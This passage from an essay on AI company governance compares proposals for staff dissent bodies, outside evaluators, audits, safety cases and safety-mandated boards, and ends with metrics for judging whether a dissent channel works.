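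Each year the body would tell all the company's AI staff how many times leaders had overruled it. Staff could also ask whether leaders had overruled a finding against the system they worked on and, if so, refuse to keep working on that system. This would protect people who object to a lawful contract, which most whistleblower laws don't do.

Turner tried to make the body hard to abolish quietly. The company would have to give staff 30 days' notice before dissolving it or cutting its budget, and disclose any unresolved findings. If too few members remained to hold a review, new sensitive contracts would have to wait. The body would have binding power in one area, since removing the systems that monitor how governments use sensitive AI would require its approval.

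The design has weaknesses. The chief scientist would appoint every member and could remove any of them with a written explanation, so a chief scientist who favoured a contract could choose a compliant body. A company lawyer would attend the body's meetings to keep them legally confidential, so staff would see how often leaders overruled it but not why, and might not know whether any override was justified. Turner also admits that he included the right to go to the board as something he could give up in negotiations, although it is the only route around a chief executive who won't listen.

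Even so, the design would have required Google's leaders in April 2026 to explain in writing, before signing, why they were accepting a contract that allowed any lawful use. They might still have signed it, but the staff would have known that somebody had examined their objection and who had overruled it.

### Earned trust or written limits

Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, doubts such bodies work. DeepMind's founders tried and failed to negotiate a semi-independent structure within Google. In a passage Turner quotes from the book *The Infinity Machine*, Hassabis says a governance board "probably wouldn't do the right thing when it came to the crunch". He also thinks firm limits set years in advance will probably be in the wrong places. He decided instead to build trust with Google's leaders so that he would be part of the discussion when a safety question arose.

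The staff revolt that brought Sam Altman back to OpenAI suggests that a board without enough trust inside the company may lose its authority the first time it exercises that authority.

Turner replies that a person at the table faces the same pressure as a board, with less transparency and worse incentives. That person may own shares, have friends among the other executives, and see himself as part of the company. Turner's main evidence is the Pentagon contract, in which Google secured no binding limits although Hassabis was in a position to influence it. He asks when a seat at the table would secure an enforceable clause if it couldn't secure one there.

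Hassabis may have prevented something worse, or won other arguments that outsiders haven't heard about. His approach is very difficult to assess because private arguments, unlike overrides of a board, leave no record. Outsiders can't distinguish an executive who lost six of them from one who never argued.

The two men disagree less than this suggests. Turner's design still depends on trusting the chief scientist to appoint a reasonable body. Hassabis supports outside rules and, according to *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*, has called for a US standards body for the most advanced AI, modelled on FINRA, which supervises American stockbrokers. So he isn't asking the public to rely on trust alone. But a standards body would take time to create, and until then the staff at Google DeepMind have to rely on the trust he has earned.

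For AI developers, written limits seem safer than relying on trust. When trust fails, staff may find out from a late-night group chat. A company can openly revise a written limit that turns out to be in the wrong place.

### Evaluators, audits and safety cases

By December 2026 AI developers had tried several kinds of outside check, mostly on terms they set themselves. One is to embed evaluators from another organisation in the company. These evaluators can see much of what staff see, but they don't depend on the company for promotion.

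The trial review by METR and another evaluator found new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, but the company redacted some of the findings. An outside evaluator that needs the company's permission to enter, look and publish is not fully independent. A contract could reduce this dependence by guaranteeing access for two years and letting the evaluator say publicly when the company had withheld something.

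If a law requires outside audits, as Illinois's SB 315 does, a developer can't cancel one when it expects a bad result. But an auditor, like an employee, will struggle to show that a company broke a vague promise. An annual audit also can't stop a release that happens between audits, though the prospect of the next one may make managers more careful.

A safety case is a structured argument, made before the developer acts and backed by evidence, that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. Hastings-Woodhouse would require one before training begins, after the main stage of training, before internal use, and whenever the developer gives a model more access. A board of technical experts would have to approve each step by a large majority. The burden of proof would fall on the developer, as it fell on the drug company in Kelsey's case.

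She acknowledges that nobody can yet write a complete safety case for models much more advanced than today's, and concludes that developers would probably have to pause. Critics could fairly call that a disguised ban. A company under pressure might also produce a long, impressive safety case that the board can't fault, because the people who wrote it know the model better than the board does. One remedy would be to pay a second team to argue in writing that the model is unsafe, and give the board both documents.

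Developers have adopted a weaker version. Google DeepMind said in 2025 that it would review safety cases before releasing models that reached certain levels of danger, and before some large internal uses. The company sets those levels and judges the cases itself.

### Boards and trusts with a safety mandate

OpenAI says its board's safety committee can delay a release until the committee's concerns are resolved. Anthropic has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees own no shares in the company and can choose a majority of its directors. Both arrangements give power over the company to people whose main job is something other than increasing its profits.

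Neither guarantees that an employee's objection will reach the directors. Directors meet occasionally and know mostly what executives tell them. The same problem kept NASA's top officials from hearing concerns about Challenger's seals. The trust's power is also indirect, because it chooses directors but doesn't approve releases. A large enough majority of Anthropic's shareholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

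Both would be more useful to our engineer if she could write to them directly and they had their own technical staff to check her claim. They could also publish how many releases they had considered, how many they had delayed, and how many had gone ahead over a safety team's objection.

### What binding authority costs

Binding authority causes delays, some of which will be mistakes. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the stricter drug law of 1962 had sharply reduced the number of new medicines and harmed patients more than it helped them. Others replied that the number had begun to fall earlier. But Peltzman identified a real bias toward delay, because a reviewer who approves a harmful drug may end up in the newspapers, while nobody can name the patients who died waiting for a good one. A safety team could likewise become too cautious about a model that would help doctors.

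Companies can limit this drawback by having a safety team's objection expire every ten working days unless the team renews it by citing new evidence or an unfinished test. The team then couldn't block a release just by doing nothing. The chief executive could handle the remaining cases by overruling the team in writing.

The people who hold the authority may also come to share the views of those they oversee, which is known as capture. The Federal Aviation Administration could have kept the Boeing 737 MAX on the ground, but it certified the aircraft after delegating much of the checking to Boeing's own employees. Its binding authority didn't help because the people using it relied on the company. A safety team whose members hope to move into product jobs could have the same problem.

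Colleagues may also become less watchful once they know someone else can stop a release. An engineer who sees an odd test result may assume that the safety team has already noticed it. A company should therefore keep asking individual engineers what worries them, even after the safety team has approved the release.

AI developers worry most about losing ground to less careful rivals. If a company is three months ahead of its nearest competitor, two six-week delays by its safety team would use up that lead. Whether this is too much depends on how much more dangerous the competitor is, and executives have an interest in overestimating that. A law that applied to every developer would avoid most of the problem within one country. Without such a law, a company could still reserve long delays for serious dangers and answer other objections within days.

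### How to tell whether a channel works

A company can check whether its dissent channel works by tracking how many concerns staff file, how many it answers in time, how many lead to a change, and what happens over the next two years to the people who filed them.

Suppose staff file 60 concerns in a year and the company answers 54 of them within ten working days. If the six late answers all concerned a model that the company released before answering, the channel failed when it mattered most, despite an on-time response rate of 90%. The company should therefore also count the objections that were still open when the disputed action went ahead.

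Some objections will be mistaken, so no particular share of them should be expected to lead to a change. But it would be suspicious if a company released many models over several years and no objection led to a change. Managers could inflate the share by making trivial changes, such as rewording a warning. An outsider could read a random sample of closed cases and judge whether each answer addressed the objection and whether the company made any change it promised.

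Tracking the careers of people who object is the slowest measure and perhaps the most revealing. The company has to compare objectors with similar colleagues who filed nothing, which is hard when few people object. Suppose 15% of those colleagues leave within two years. If three of ten objectors leave, the difference could easily be chance, because three or more would leave about 18% of the time even if objecting had no effect. If nine of 30 leave, the probability of at least that many leaving by chance is about 3%. A small safety team may never have 30 objectors, so developers could send their figures to an outside body that combines them.
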